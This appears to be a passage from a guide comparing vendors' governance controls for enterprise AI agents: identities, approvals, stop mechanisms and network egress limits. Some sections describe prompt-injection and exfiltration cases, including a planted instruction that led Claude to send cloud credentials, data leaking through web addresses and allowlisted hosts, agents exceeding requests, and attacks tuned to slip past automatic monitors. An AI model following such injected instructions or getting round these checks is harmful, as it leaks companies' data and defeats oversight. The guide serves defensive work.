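
Microsoft is hard to place in the same scheme, because Agent 365 oversees agents that other products build and run. The table therefore combines Agent 365 with Entra (Microsoft's identity service) and Copilot Studio (its tool for building agents).

| Layer | Anthropic (Claude Cowork) | OpenAI (ChatGPT workspace agents) | GitHub (Copilot) | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
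| Organization switch | On by default; cloud sessions off by default on Enterprise | Off at launch on Enterprise | On, off, left to each organization, or on for selected ones | Administrators can block or delete individual agents |
| Group role | Most permissive role wins | Most permissive role wins, except under Lockdown Mode | Usually the least restrictive organization wins | Administrators choose which users receive an agent |
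| Connector | Set for each role, under an organization-wide limit | Apps allowed for each role | MCP allowlist in local clients; separate setup for the cloud agent | The agent's builder adds connectors in Copilot Studio |
| Single action | Each tool allowed, subject to approval, or blocked | Read and write actions on or off; builders set each agent's actions | Allow, ask and deny rules in Visual Studio Code | Entra rules cover whole resources, such as HR systems |
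| Parameters | No limit in the role settings | Limits for the workspace or for one agent | Exact start command for local MCP servers | Depends on the product that runs the agent |
| Source system | Checks the connected account | Checks the employee's account or the shared one | Checks the account the MCP server uses | Checks the user's, the builder's or the agent's account |
| Plan | Roles on Enterprise only | Roles on Enterprise and some education and healthcare plans | Copilot Business or Enterprise | Agent 365 costs extra unless the customer has Microsoft 365 E7 |

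Smaller customers often can't buy these controls separately. On Anthropic's Team plan, an owner can only turn Cowork on for all members or for none. ChatGPT Business has no custom roles either, and its apps start enabled, whereas new apps on the Enterprise plan generally start disabled. When Microsoft (2026) released Agent 365 in May, it charged $15 a month for each person who manages agents or uses them for work. If all 300 employees at the linen supplier used agents, it would cost $54,000 a year. According to Microsoft, administrators can view the list of agents without a special licence, but they need one to apply Entra's access rules to those agents.

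No plan lets a company turn off projects or plugins separately from the rest of Cowork, although a company can hide or require particular plugins. In ChatGPT, administrators can't limit an instructions-only plugin to one role. Once they enable it for the workspace, other eligible employees can use it even if their role shows it as disabled.

GitHub has separate policies for its Copilot cloud agent and the agents it hosts from other vendors, such as Claude and Codex. A company that turns off only Copilot cloud agent after an incident could leave the others running.

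People who can edit roles can often get around the limits those roles set. With Anthropic's controls, an employee who has permission to manage identity and access can change their own role to gain an owner's administrative rights. GitHub's *Delegate AI controls management to members of your enterprise* describes a narrower permission, which lets someone manage AI settings without owning the whole enterprise account.

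### Whose account the agent uses

All these layers help less if the agent signs in to the ledger as someone other than the employee using it. The agent can sign in with the employee's account, a connection the builder set up for everyone, or its own identity.

When an agent uses the employee's account, the ledger applies the rights that the employee already has. Claude's connectors normally work this way. Each employee signs in, or the company's identity provider connects them automatically. When the analyst runs the invoice task, the agent can read every record the analyst can, including payroll and suppliers' bank details, unless the connector settings prevent it. When a salesperson runs a copy of the task, the ledger checks the salesperson's account and refuses access.

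A builder's shared connection removes that check. Suppose the analyst publishes the invoice agent in ChatGPT with their own ledger account attached. A salesperson who can't open the ledger asks the agent for a hotel's balance and a supplier's bank details. The ledger returns both because the requests come through the analyst's account, which has access. The analyst may have told the agent to discuss only overdue invoices, but the language model may not follow that instruction.

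The salesperson might also ask the agent to write off a client's late fee. By default, ChatGPT asks the person running the agent, in this case the salesperson, for approval before write actions. If the salesperson approved, the ledger would record that the analyst wrote off the fee.

OpenAI warns about this and recommends a service account, which belongs to a system instead of a person, with access only to what the agent needs. Administrators can also decide which roles may publish agents with shared connections. In Slack, where every connection must be shared, OpenAI advises builders who use a personal account to keep the agent in a trusted channel with only company employees.

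Copilot Studio has the same problem. Builders can attach their own credentials to an agent's tools, and Microsoft warns that this can expose data or abilities that users shouldn't have. It suggests using the builder's credentials for low-risk lookups, such as a support phone number or a weather forecast, and each user's own sign-in when access should depend on who is asking. On August 25, 2026, administrators got a setting that forbids builder credentials, but it is off by default, according to a Microsoft notice that itelio reposted.

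An agent can also have its own identity. Entra can give an agent an account that administrators manage much as they manage an employee's. Administrators can also tag agents and write rules based on the tags, such as Microsoft's example of a rule that lets only HR-approved agents reach HR systems. Each agent can have a sponsor, a person responsible for it. When Agent 365 launched in May, agents with their own access could work in the background, but those that take part in a team's work were still in preview. Anthropic does something similar in Slack. According to Harmonic Security, Claude acts there through its own service accounts, and its access depends on the channel rather than on who is asking.

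For the invoice task, the supplier could create an account that can read customer invoices and payment dates but not payroll or bank details, and that sends mail from a shared accounts address. The ledger would record that the agent, not the analyst, had looked up an invoice, which is the separation the OpenID Foundation asked for.

But a salesperson who uses this agent still gets the agent's access instead of their own, so they could see what every hotel owes. A separate identity lets the company limit what the agent can access, but everyone who uses the agent gets that same access. If even balances are confidential, the supplier has to limit who can run the agent or go back to individual sign-ins.

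### Finding agents and keeping out personal accounts

A company can set permissions only for the agents it knows about, and surveys suggest that many companies have agents they don't know about. No single list covers every agent, so a company has to build its inventory from several sources.

Vendors' consoles are the easiest place to see which agents exist. OpenAI's shows administrators the agents in their workspace and how much people use them, and OpenAI supplies each agent's full configuration through an interface for compliance software. GitHub's list of agent sessions covers only the last 24 hours, so a task that runs every Monday would no longer appear by Wednesday, although the audit log keeps a longer record.

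To find agents that employees install themselves, an organization has to search company computers. In May, Microsoft started using Defender and Intune to look for OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that runs on the user's own machine, though only on Windows devices at that stage. It said it would add Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent. For each agent found, Microsoft also planned to show the MCP servers the agent connects to, the accounts it uses and the cloud resources those accounts can reach. To find agents that developers build on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, Microsoft began copying those platforms' own lists of agents into Agent 365, in preview.

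A list of agents still doesn't show who is responsible for each one. Microsoft raised this question in November when it announced how many agents its customers had registered.

None of these methods finds an employee who opens a personal Claude account in a browser and uploads the list of debtors. A company can block such accounts on its network with tenant restrictions, a method Anthropic supports. The company sends its web traffic through a proxy, a server between its computers and the internet. The proxy decrypts each request to Anthropic, adds the ID of the company's Claude organization, and re-encrypts it. Anthropic then refuses any account that doesn't belong to that organization, and the employee sees a message about network policy.

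Harmonic Security argues that an administrator's settings are "a suggestion, not a control" if an employee can switch to a personal account on the same computer. That describes the risk fairly, though many employees will follow a rule even when they could get around it.

Tenant restrictions also have gaps. They cover the website, the desktop app and programs that connect with an API key or a sign-in token, but Harmonic Security notes that Anthropic doesn't list its mobile apps or Chrome extension as covered. Traffic from a phone on mobile data or a home computer usually doesn't go through the company's proxy. The method works only for Claude, so other vendors' products need other measures, and it is available only to Enterprise customers and organizations that use Anthropic's developer console. Harmonic Security suggests that Team customers consider blocking Claude's website completely, which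 also blocks the company's own account.

OpenAI lets Enterprise customers block employees from connecting their work accounts to personal ChatGPT workspaces. In its example, Alice works at Acme and tries to connect her work account, alice@acme.com, to her personal workspace. ChatGPT blocks the connection if Acme has asked OpenAI to restrict its domain. The restriction covers about 30 apps, including Gmail, SharePoint and Slack. It doesn't remove connections Alice has already made or stop her from downloading a file and uploading it by hand.

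A separate setting lets administrators stop employees from connecting personal accounts to the company's ChatGPT workspace. Administrators list the permitted email domains for each app, but an empty list permits every domain.

### When an employee leaves

Suppose the analyst resigns. If the invoice agent runs under the analyst's own sign-in, closing the account will normally stop the agent. That is safe, but the hotels will stop getting reminders, and it may take a while for anyone to notice.

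The shared version is more troublesome because the agent stays in the sales team's directory, and the ledger may keep accepting its connection if the company closes only the analyst's ChatGPT account. Settings at the AI vendor are separate from approvals at the source system. OpenAI points out, for instance, that changing which future actions an app may use doesn't withdraw consent already given to the app's provider. Someone therefore has to revoke the connection in the ledger too, along with the access token for any other program a builder set up to start the agent.

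Ownership can also cause problems when an agent's owner leaves. In ChatGPT, colleagues with editing rights can change the agent's instructions and publish new versions, but they can't delete or transfer it, and some of its app accounts may belong to the owner. The analyst should hand over the agent before their last day, and the new owner should replace the ledger connection instead of inheriting it. If nobody does this, administrators can unpublish or delete the agent. Deletion is permanent, so unpublishing is the better choice until someone has checked whether the company still needs the agent or its records.

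An agent with its own identity keeps working after the analyst responsible for it leaves the company. Its routine tasks, such as sending Monday reminders, continue, but the company has to name a new sponsor because closing the analyst's account doesn't turn the agent off. According to Microsoft, administrators can assign an agent a new owner directly from the Agent 365 registry, or block the agent while they decide.

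## Approvals, automatic modes and stopping an agent

A permission holds until someone changes it, whereas an approval covers a particular action while the agent is working, such as sending a reminder to a hotel. An approval is often the last chance to prevent that action. Organizations asked for selective approvals, automatic blocking and an immediate stop. Vendors offer all of these in some form, but their defaults differ, and the stop isn't always immediate.

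### From proposal to email

Suppose the linen supplier's agent has found 40 hotels with overdue invoices and written the first reminder. The language model outputs a proposed call to the email connector's "send message" tool, with the recipient, subject and text. The surrounding software holds the call until it has determined how to handle it.

The software first classifies the action. Products generally let agents read without asking but pause before write actions. Claude Cowork relies on the tool's maker to label it as read-only. If the supplier's own developer built the ledger's MCP server without labels, Cowork treats "search invoices" the same as "write off invoice", and the analyst has to approve harmless searches. This is a safe way to handle missing labels, and adding them removes the extra prompts. But a write tool wrongly labeled as read-only could run without a prompt.

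A missing label can also remove a check. In Cowork's automatic mode, a tool with the employee's standing approval normally runs unchecked, but Anthropic makes an exception for tools that their connector marks as destructive, such as one that deletes data. If the connector's maker forgot to mark such a tool, it runs unchecked too.

In manual mode, the analyst then sees the request and allows or denies it. In automatic mode, a separate check looks for dangers such as data leaving the company or signs of prompt injection. If the check blocks the action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the analyst. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about every step. The software then runs or refuses the call and can send a record of the decision to the customer's monitoring system.

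Anthropic describes approvals for connector write tools as "per task", so after the analyst approves the first reminder email, the other 39 may go out without a prompt. A newer setting, "Always ask", makes Claude ask before each use of a chosen tool. Anthropic is still rolling it out, and it covers only that tool, so Claude may be able to get the same information through another one. An employee can also override the setting by tapping "Always allow" on a phone.

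### Who can relax the rule

In ChatGPT workspace agents, write actions require approval by default ("Always ask"). The agent's builder can change this to "Never ask" or, for some apps, set different rules for specific actions. OpenAI advises care with anything that can send, edit, post or delete content. An administrator can disable a write action, but neither OpenAI's help page nor its security overview describes a setting that keeps the action available and makes approval mandatory. If the analyst publishes the invoice agent with "Never ask", the salespeople who run it won't be asked to approve its write actions.

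Cowork lets employees choose their mode within limits the organization's owner sets. Standing approval for connector write tools is off by default, and while it is off, Cowork ignores any "Always allow" choices employees saved earlier for those tools. The "Automatically approve" mode is available unless an owner removes it, and employees can switch to it mid-task.

An owner could easily miss that keeping both defaults ensures a check on the emails, but not necessarily by a person. With standing approval off, the email tool stays at "Needs approval". According to Anthropic's table of modes, a tool at that level needs the employee's approval in manual mode, but in automatic mode it runs without approval unless the check flags the action.

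The default mode for new tasks also matters, since many people never change it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that automatic mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Team plan. Enterprise tasks still start in manual mode, except in the Chrome side panel, and Anthropic has promised to email Enterprise administrators before that changes. An owner on either plan can keep manual mode as the default without removing automatic mode.

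Cowork has also had a mode called "Skip all approvals", in which the agent's actions go unchecked unless they use a tool set to "Always ask". The combined chat and agent product offers only the manual and automatic modes. Anthropic's page for business customers describes no setting that removes "Skip all approvals", so a company that still uses the separate products should find out whether its employees can select it.

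Vendors set some approval requirements themselves. Claude asks before it permanently deletes files, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* mentions websites where Claude needs approval for every action.

### How carefully people read the prompts

The best numbers come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, whose users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we contain Claude across products*, put the figure at about 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so neither figure proves that people approve without reading. A more telling figure is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do say no when a question seems worth their attention.

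Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer without running the command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

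Programmers at work might do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, or they might do worse if they face a deadline and a hundred prompts a day. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to these differences, and it fits what developers told Salerno and colleagues about their own habits.

Approvals may work differently in office work than in coding. A finance analyst can judge an email to a hotel more easily than a programmer can judge a long shell command, and would probably notice a reminder addressed to the wrong customer. But a thief's account number looks much like any other, and after reviewing 30 similar emails, few people would compare it with the real one.

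### How often automatic checks err

Anthropic ran its automatic check on the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The check blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only six of the commands that the check let through, so 110 got past both. Together, the check and the testers would have blocked 89.6%, so a tired reviewer apparently adds little protection.

Other tests gave different error rates, because they used different dangers:

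- In Anthropic's earlier article, the check caught about 83% of "overeager" behaviour, in which an agent goes beyond what the user asked for.
- Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those it had missed before, but it also missed about 2% of those it had caught.
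- Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models with the check switched on.

The last result is less informative about the check than it looks, because nearly all the protection came from the models. Without the check, only 0.09% of the attacks on them succeeded. The rate was 5.83% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working in a coding agent with a similar review mode, though OpenAI released a new version of that mode shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

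Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. A language model graded the sessions. Users had picked their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

These figures all concern code and come from Anthropic, a vendor that benefits when customers let agents run longer. Anthropic used the findings to improve automatic mode across its products but has not published equivalent measurements for Cowork. It also does not report how often the check blocked harmless actions in the experiment. The closest substitute is a figure from the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block.

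### Should a machine approve the emails?

The argument for automatic checks is that people bypass permission checks when prompts annoy them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with all permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point done that or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Gusto adopted automatic mode because its engineers were bypassing the checks to avoid prompts. For many employees, the realistic alternative to an automatic check is no check, so an 89% catch rate is a large improvement.

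The argument against relying on an automatic check is that it misses the same attacks at every company that uses it. People's mistakes vary more, and a reminder that one analyst carelessly approves might look wrong to another. An attacker can buy a subscription, try different wordings until one passes the check, and send that one to thousands of firms. Even a very low miss rate on today's attacks is weak evidence that the check would stop an attack tuned in this way.

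The check also compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for, which doesn't help when the request itself is harmful. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt that looked like ordinary setup work but included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented this. It has since added rules under which the check should never approve sending secrets outside the company, but it has not published a repeat of the exercise.

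For the invoice task, ordinary errors may be the bigger gap. The check screens for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and for signs that someone has hijacked the agent. It has no information about the extension that a sales manager agreed to by phone. The analyst asked the agent to email hotels about payment, so a polite email requesting the wrong amount would very likely pass.

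Anthropic advises users to closely monitor work that involves money or messages sent in their name, and to consider manual mode for it. A more selective arrangement would probably suit the supplier better. The agent could run the searches in automatic mode and draft all 40 reminders, then list the recipients, amounts and bank details for the analyst to approve all at once. The analyst would then review something closer to a plan, which people seem to examine properly, instead of 40 small prompts.

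### Scheduled tasks

Nobody is at a desk when the invoice task starts at six on Monday morning. If the email tool needs approval, a scheduled task in Cowork "may wait for your answer or finish without the tool". An employee can also approve the tool in advance by opening the task, setting it to manual mode and choosing "Allow for all scheduled runs". In ChatGPT, a builder who wants a scheduled agent to send email unattended has an obvious reason to choose "Never ask".

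Approval in advance is weaker than approval at the time of the action. In October the analyst approves emails that the agent will write in December, in response to letters that customers haven't sent yet. The analyst can judge the instructions and the choice of tools, but not the recipients or amounts. The mode an owner picks for new tasks also doesn't change existing scheduled tasks, so a company that tightens its defaults still has to review each of those tasks.

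The supplier could avoid most of this by scheduling only the drafting. The agent would have the reminders ready on Monday, and they would go out once the analyst had read them. The schedule would then save less time, and this approach wouldn't help with tasks that require the agent to act overnight.

### Interrupting, suspending and revoking

The employee can usually stop an agent faster than anyone else. In Cowork, the analyst can refuse the agent's next request or intervene in the running task, including from a phone. Closing the laptop doesn't stop a cloud session.

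Interrupting an agent only works if somebody is watching it. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more. They seem to watch for trouble instead of reading every step. Anthropic doubts that this is enough, because noticing that an agent is drifting off course takes expertise and gets harder with several agents at once.

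An administrator can intervene without being in the agent's session. The news report *ChatGPT workspace agents launch for business teams* mentions that administrators can suspend an agent, and OpenAI's security overview refers to unpublishing and deleting. Neither that overview nor OpenAI's help page explains whether these steps halt a run already under way. A customer can find out beforehand by trying each step during a run of a test agent that emails only the customer's own staff.

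An administrator can disable the identity of any agent that has its own identity in Entra. Users then can't open the agent, and it gets no new access tokens, the temporary credentials it uses to access other systems. The employee responsible for the agent can also disable its identity, but according to *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), only an owner or administrator can re-enable it. That seems sensible, because stopping an agent unnecessarily usually does less damage than restarting it too soon.

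Microsoft also offers something close to a master switch for agents. *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how to block tokens for every agent in the organization, with separate rules for agents that have their own user accounts and for people who sign in to agents. Microsoft recommends running the rules in report-only mode first, because Copilot Studio agents and other features may fail, sometimes without a clear error. A company that skips this test may first discover those failures during an emergency.

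Disabling an identity doesn't cancel a token the agent already holds. Microsoft generally rechecks its rules when the agent asks for a new token, and Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) puts the normal wait at 60 to 90 minutes. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation can cut this to minutes when an administrator disables or deletes an application's identity. But it covers only some applications, mainly those a company built for itself, and only their access to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data. A customer shouldn't assume its agents qualify. Other systems, such as the supplier's ledger, may also keep their own sessions open.

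Many agents have no identity of their own to disable. According to Microsoft, they most often use the signed-in employee's identity. Disabling that account also locks out the employee.

### Microsoft's tools for risky agents

Until recently, Entra could only allow an agent or block it. As Microsoft explained in March 2026, Entra can ask a person with a suspicious sign-in for a second proof of identity, but an agent can't supply one.

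*Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) announced tools in October that are meant to fill the gap. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) describes three parts. The first limits an agent's access to what its assignment requires, only for as long as the assignment requires it, and never beyond the rights of the employee who sponsors the agent. The second continually rates the agent's risk. The third uses that rating during the task and can limit the agent to reading data, require a person's approval for a serious action, or isolate or stop the agent.

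This is close to what organizations have asked for, but it isn't finished. In November Microsoft moved the risk rating to preview, so customers can try it before general release. Microsoft is also giving Entra identities to agents from other companies, which would let a customer revoke their access in the same place. Its list of these agents includes Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents but not Claude Cowork.

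The tools also depend on detecting that something is wrong. The signals Microsoft lists for its existing risk levels include access to unfamiliar systems, sudden bursts of sign-ins and repeated failed access attempts. An agent that emails the wrong bank details to the usual hotels from the usual account might trigger none of them.

### Fifteen emails sent, 25 to go

Say the analyst spots the false account number after the agent has sent 15 of the 40 reminders. At one email every 20 seconds, the other 25 will take a little over eight minutes.

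| Response | The other 25 emails | Next Monday's run |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst interrupts the task | Stop, apart from any already on its way | Goes ahead |
| The analyst cancels only the schedule | Go out | Doesn't happen |
| An administrator unpublishes the ChatGPT agent | May go out; test this beforehand | May go ahead; test this too |
| An administrator disables the agent's Entra identity | Probably go out, because the current token still works | Fails when the agent asks for a new token |
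| An administrator revokes the connection at the email service | Stop, if the service ends open sessions at once | Starts but can't send |
| Microsoft's new tools remove write access | Stop once the restriction takes effect | Can read invoices but not send, until someone restores access |

The analyst should therefore interrupt the agent before calling the administrator. If the administrator's action took effect only after the normal wait for a token to expire, the agent would finish long before then. Even an action that took effect "within minutes" might be too slow.

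None of these responses can recall the 15 emails. In ChatGPT, the builder can republish an earlier version of the agent, but that doesn't undo what the agent has already done. OpenAI tells customers to decide how they will review, reverse and respond to agents' changes before rolling out any agent that can write to other systems. In this case, someone would need to phone the 15 hotels, preferably before their accounts departments pay.

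Stopping the agent can also leave the work half done. If the agent was sending all its emails before recording any in the ledger, the ledger will show no reminders, and a corrected run will email the same 15 hotels again. The analyst can avoid this by telling the agent to record each reminder before starting the next.

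## Network limits: where an agent can send data

An egress control limits the outside network addresses an agent can connect to. It is meant to prevent losses that can't be reversed, such as a stranger downloading the supplier's list of debtors. The supplier can't get that list back, whereas it can correct a wrong account number by phoning 15 hotels.

In *OpenAI Help*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI system. The system can read private data, reads text an attacker may have written, and can send information out. The invoice agent meets all three. It needs the ledger and the customers' letters to do its job, so its ability to send information out is the easiest to restrict.

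### How the check works

Suppose the agent writes a short program to match invoices with payments, and the program needs a package of ready-made code from an online library. The program sends its request through a proxy between the agent's workspace and the internet. The proxy checks the library's address against the company's allowlist. If the address is on the list, the proxy forwards the request and returns the library's response. Otherwise, it blocks the request and the program gets an error.

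The proxy applies the same rules whether the analyst asked for the connection, the model made a mistake or an attacker planted an instruction. Unlike the automatic checks in Claude's automatic mode, it doesn't have to interpret what an action means. A firm boundary can also reduce how often users are asked for approval. Anthropic reports that permission prompts in Claude Code fell by 84% after it added a sandbox that blocks network access by default.

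The check has to run where the agent can't change it, because an agent can run code and edit files in its workspace. If the allowlist were an ordinary file there, a hidden instruction could make the agent add an address. In cloud sessions, Anthropic runs the proxy outside the sandbox and sends all of the sandbox's traffic through it. In local sessions, the virtual machine on the laptop filters its own traffic, which is probably weaker protection than the cloud setup if malicious code takes full control of the virtual machine.

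Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* describes four settings for an organization's owner:

- no network access
- access to package libraries only
- access to package libraries and any domains the owner adds
- access to all domains except those on Anthropic's legal blocklist

New Enterprise organizations start with no network access. Anthropic gives two conflicting defaults for the Team plan on the same page, so an owner should check the setting itself.

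A change to the allowed domains affects only sessions that start after it. If an administrator removes a domain while a suspicious task is running, the task can still reach that domain until someone stops the task.

### What the setting leaves out

Turning off network access removes the risk that someone tricks Claude into sending data to an outside server, but only for code in the sandbox. Anthropic tells customers that doing so "eliminates this risk entirely", yet also says the setting doesn't apply to web search, web fetch (opening a page by its address) or MCP connections, including the Chrome extension. An owner has to restrict each of these separately.

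| Way out | Does the network setting apply? | Separate control | Where traffic leaves from in a cloud session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code the agent runs | Yes | None needed | Anthropic's servers |
| Web search | No | Switch for chat and Cowork | Anthropic's servers |
| Web fetch | No | No switch listed; opens only search results and addresses the user has shared | Anthropic's servers |
| Remote connectors | No | Connector and tool permissions | Anthropic's servers |
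| MCP servers on the laptop | No | Device setting that disables them | Nowhere, because these servers don't run in cloud sessions |
| Claude in Chrome | No | Its own switch and a site list | The employee's computer |
| Browser in the Claude desktop app | Follows the site list instead | Its own switch and the same site list | The employee's computer |

Anthropic's documents conflict on whether the network setting applies to web fetches in local sessions. Its older architecture overview states that the setting does apply. A customer can check by turning network access off and asking a local session to open a harmless page.

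Web fetch can send data out as well as read it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full address a visitor requests and commonly logs it. If an attacker persuades an agent to add a customer's balance to the end of an address, the site's owner can read the balance in the log. Anthropic restricts Claude's web fetch to search results and addresses the user has shared, which should make this harder because Claude can't open an address it has just made up.

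The two browsers share one list of allowed and blocked sites, described in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*. The list restricts only Claude. If the analyst types a blocked address into the built-in browser, the page opens with a warning banner, but Claude can't use its tools there. Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist. Harmonic Security suggests turning both browsers off or allowing only five to ten trusted sites. It also points out that Anthropic blocks only adult content and known pirate sites by default. Claude asks for permission before using a bank's website, so an owner who wants to keep it off banking sites altogether has to block them.

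### OpenAI, GitHub and Microsoft

OpenAI's network controls differ from product to product. Its coding agent, Codex, has the closest equivalent to Anthropic's setting. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a Codex task in the cloud has no internet access by default while the agent works, although the scripts that prepare its workspace have full access. Customers can allow domains separately for each environment, so allowing a domain for one project doesn't allow it for the others. They can also limit requests to types that normally only read from a site.

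On a developer's own computer, Codex can send its traffic through a similar proxy. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that connections are unrestricted if network access is on and the proxy is off, though administrators can impose network rules separately from the developer's setting. The rules OpenAI uses itself, described in *Running Codex safely*, approve its own domains and Microsoft's sign-in address in advance, block a site where anyone can post text, and limit web search to stored copies of pages.

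Enterprise administrators can also control which websites Codex uses through a browser. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes separate rules for opening a site, uploading files to it and downloading files from it. An agent could therefore be allowed to read a hotel chain's website but not to upload the debtor list there. Employees can't override these rules, but administrators can undo them by accident, because a policy marked "Stops after match" makes the software skip every policy below it, including the company's general restrictions.

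Lockdown Mode covers ChatGPT more broadly. It limits browsing to stored pages and stops ChatGPT from downloading files, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. In company workspaces it doesn't turn off every app, so administrators still have to choose which apps and actions to allow. It also doesn't affect Codex's network access, which is easy to overlook now that chat, ChatGPT Work and Codex share one desktop app (Harmonic Security, *Securing ChatGPT Work*, 2026). OpenAI's list of disabled features includes agent mode but not ChatGPT Work, which has replaced agent mode according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. Customers should therefore test whether Lockdown Mode restricts ChatGPT Work before relying on it.

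For workspace agents, OpenAI lists controls on apps, actions and the details of actions, but no domain allowlist.

GitHub offers a firewall for agentic workflows, which are automated jobs that an AI agent carries out in a code repository. According to GitHub's *Network Permissions*, the firewall wraps Copilot's command-line tool and checks each domain. The person who writes the workflow turns on the firewall in the workflow itself and can allow ready-made groups of domains, such as the package libraries for one programming language.

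Microsoft's Entra rules determine which company resources an agent can sign in to, but they don't filter the web addresses its code contacts. An agent that Entra keeps out of the HR system might still be able to send invoice data to an unknown website. Customers should ask Microsoft which outside addresses Copilot Cowork can reach, and who can change that, before giving it sensitive files.

### Approved addresses

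An allowlist usually checks where a request is going, not what it does there or whose account it uses. Suppose the supplier approves the address of its online storage service so that the agent can download price lists. If the service uses the same address for all its customers, the agent can also reach a thief's folder. Anthropic concludes that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent access to every function at that address. Outside researchers disclosed a weakness of this kind in Claude Cowork in January 2026, and Anthropic has fixed it.

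A ready-made list can give an agent access to many sites at once. Anthropic's package-library setting includes GitHub, where anyone can open an account. OpenAI's list of common dependencies for Codex contains 71 domains, including github.com, google.com and microsoft.com. These lists save developers much trial and error, but the invoice task needs almost none of these domains.

Limiting Codex to read-only requests makes an approved site considerably safer because it blocks ordinary uploads, but the agent can still send data by including it in the web address it requests. A company can reduce the risk further by approving one exact host instead of a whole domain, and by choosing services that accept only the company's own accounts.

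### Three policies for the overdue invoices

Suppose the supplier runs the invoice task as a cloud session in Claude Cowork. The agent reads the ledger and the shared drive through connectors, and its code matches invoices with payments. The code also needs a package to read some unusual files and gets the central bank's interest rate from the bank's website to calculate late fees. The short allowlist contains the package libraries and the central bank's website.

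| Step or leak | No network | Short allowlist | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ledger and the drive | Works | Works | Works |
| Match invoices with the software already installed | Works | Works | Works |
| Download the extra package | Fails | Works | Works |
| Get the interest rate with code | Fails | Works | Works |
| Email the reminders | Works | Works | Works |
| Code sends the debtor list to an unknown site | Blocked | Blocked | Possible |
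| Code sends the list to a stranger's account at an approved site | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
| Data leaves through web search, web fetch or a browser | Possible unless restricted separately | Possible unless restricted separately | Possible unless restricted separately |
| The email connector sends the list or false bank details | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The supplier loses little by giving the finance agent no network access, because the analyst can type in the interest rate and convert the unusual files by hand. The short allowlist saves that work but lets data leave through GitHub. An open network adds nothing this task needs. But if the supplier allows more addresses for its developers' other work, the finance agent can reach them too, because Anthropic's setting applies to the whole organization.

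The last row of the table matters most here. The hidden instruction in the dispute letter was to attach the list of debtors to the agent's reply. The agent would send that reply through the email connector, which the supplier has approved and the network setting doesn't cover. Blocking the connector would stop the leak, but it would also stop the reminders, so the supplier needs another check on outgoing emails, such as the analyst's review of the whole batch.

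Web search and the browsers are easier to give up because the task doesn't depend on them. Anthropic strongly advises against using either browser for financial accounts or other people's personal data.

### Inspecting the content

A content check examines what an agent is about to do or send, as well as where the data will go. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) announced one for Enterprise customers in August. Until then, the only built-in content check that could block content in time was a Claude Code feature that ran on the user's device.

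According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Inference hooks*, when an employee sends a prompt, Anthropic first sends the conversation to a server that the customer or its security supplier runs. The server has five seconds by default to answer "allow" or "deny". If it denies the request, the model never receives it, and the employee sees the reason. If the "Validate tool calls" setting is on, the server also checks the agent's proposed tool calls before any of them run.

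For the invoice task, the server could reject any email that contains a bank account number other than the supplier's. A simple program can make that comparison 40 times without becoming less accurate, so it could catch the false number that the analyst might overlook. The check runs on Anthropic's servers, so it covers both cloud and local sessions.

But the server receives only text. Claude may be able to read a scanned letter from a customer, but the server won't receive the image. The server also won't receive all the data that a program handles after the agent's tool call. If the agent runs a script that opens a file and uploads it, the server may receive the script without the file's contents. The network limit can still block that upload, which is a good reason to use both.

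Someone also has to build or buy the server, keep it fast and protect the conversations it receives. If it stops responding, the customer must either block Claude's work or let requests through unchecked. The server can't remove one sensitive line and allow the rest. Because each request includes the whole conversation, a server that checks all of it will refuse later messages until the employee removes the offending text or starts a new conversation. Customers can begin in "shadow mode", which records what the server would have blocked without blocking it.

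### Sending traffic through the company's own proxy

Many companies already send office web traffic through their own proxy, which can block addresses and inspect data. Anthropic lets administrators set a proxy for a version of Claude Desktop that accesses its model through a provider the customer chooses, such as Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic calls this setting "routing, not enforcement", because a program on the computer can still connect directly if the network allows it.

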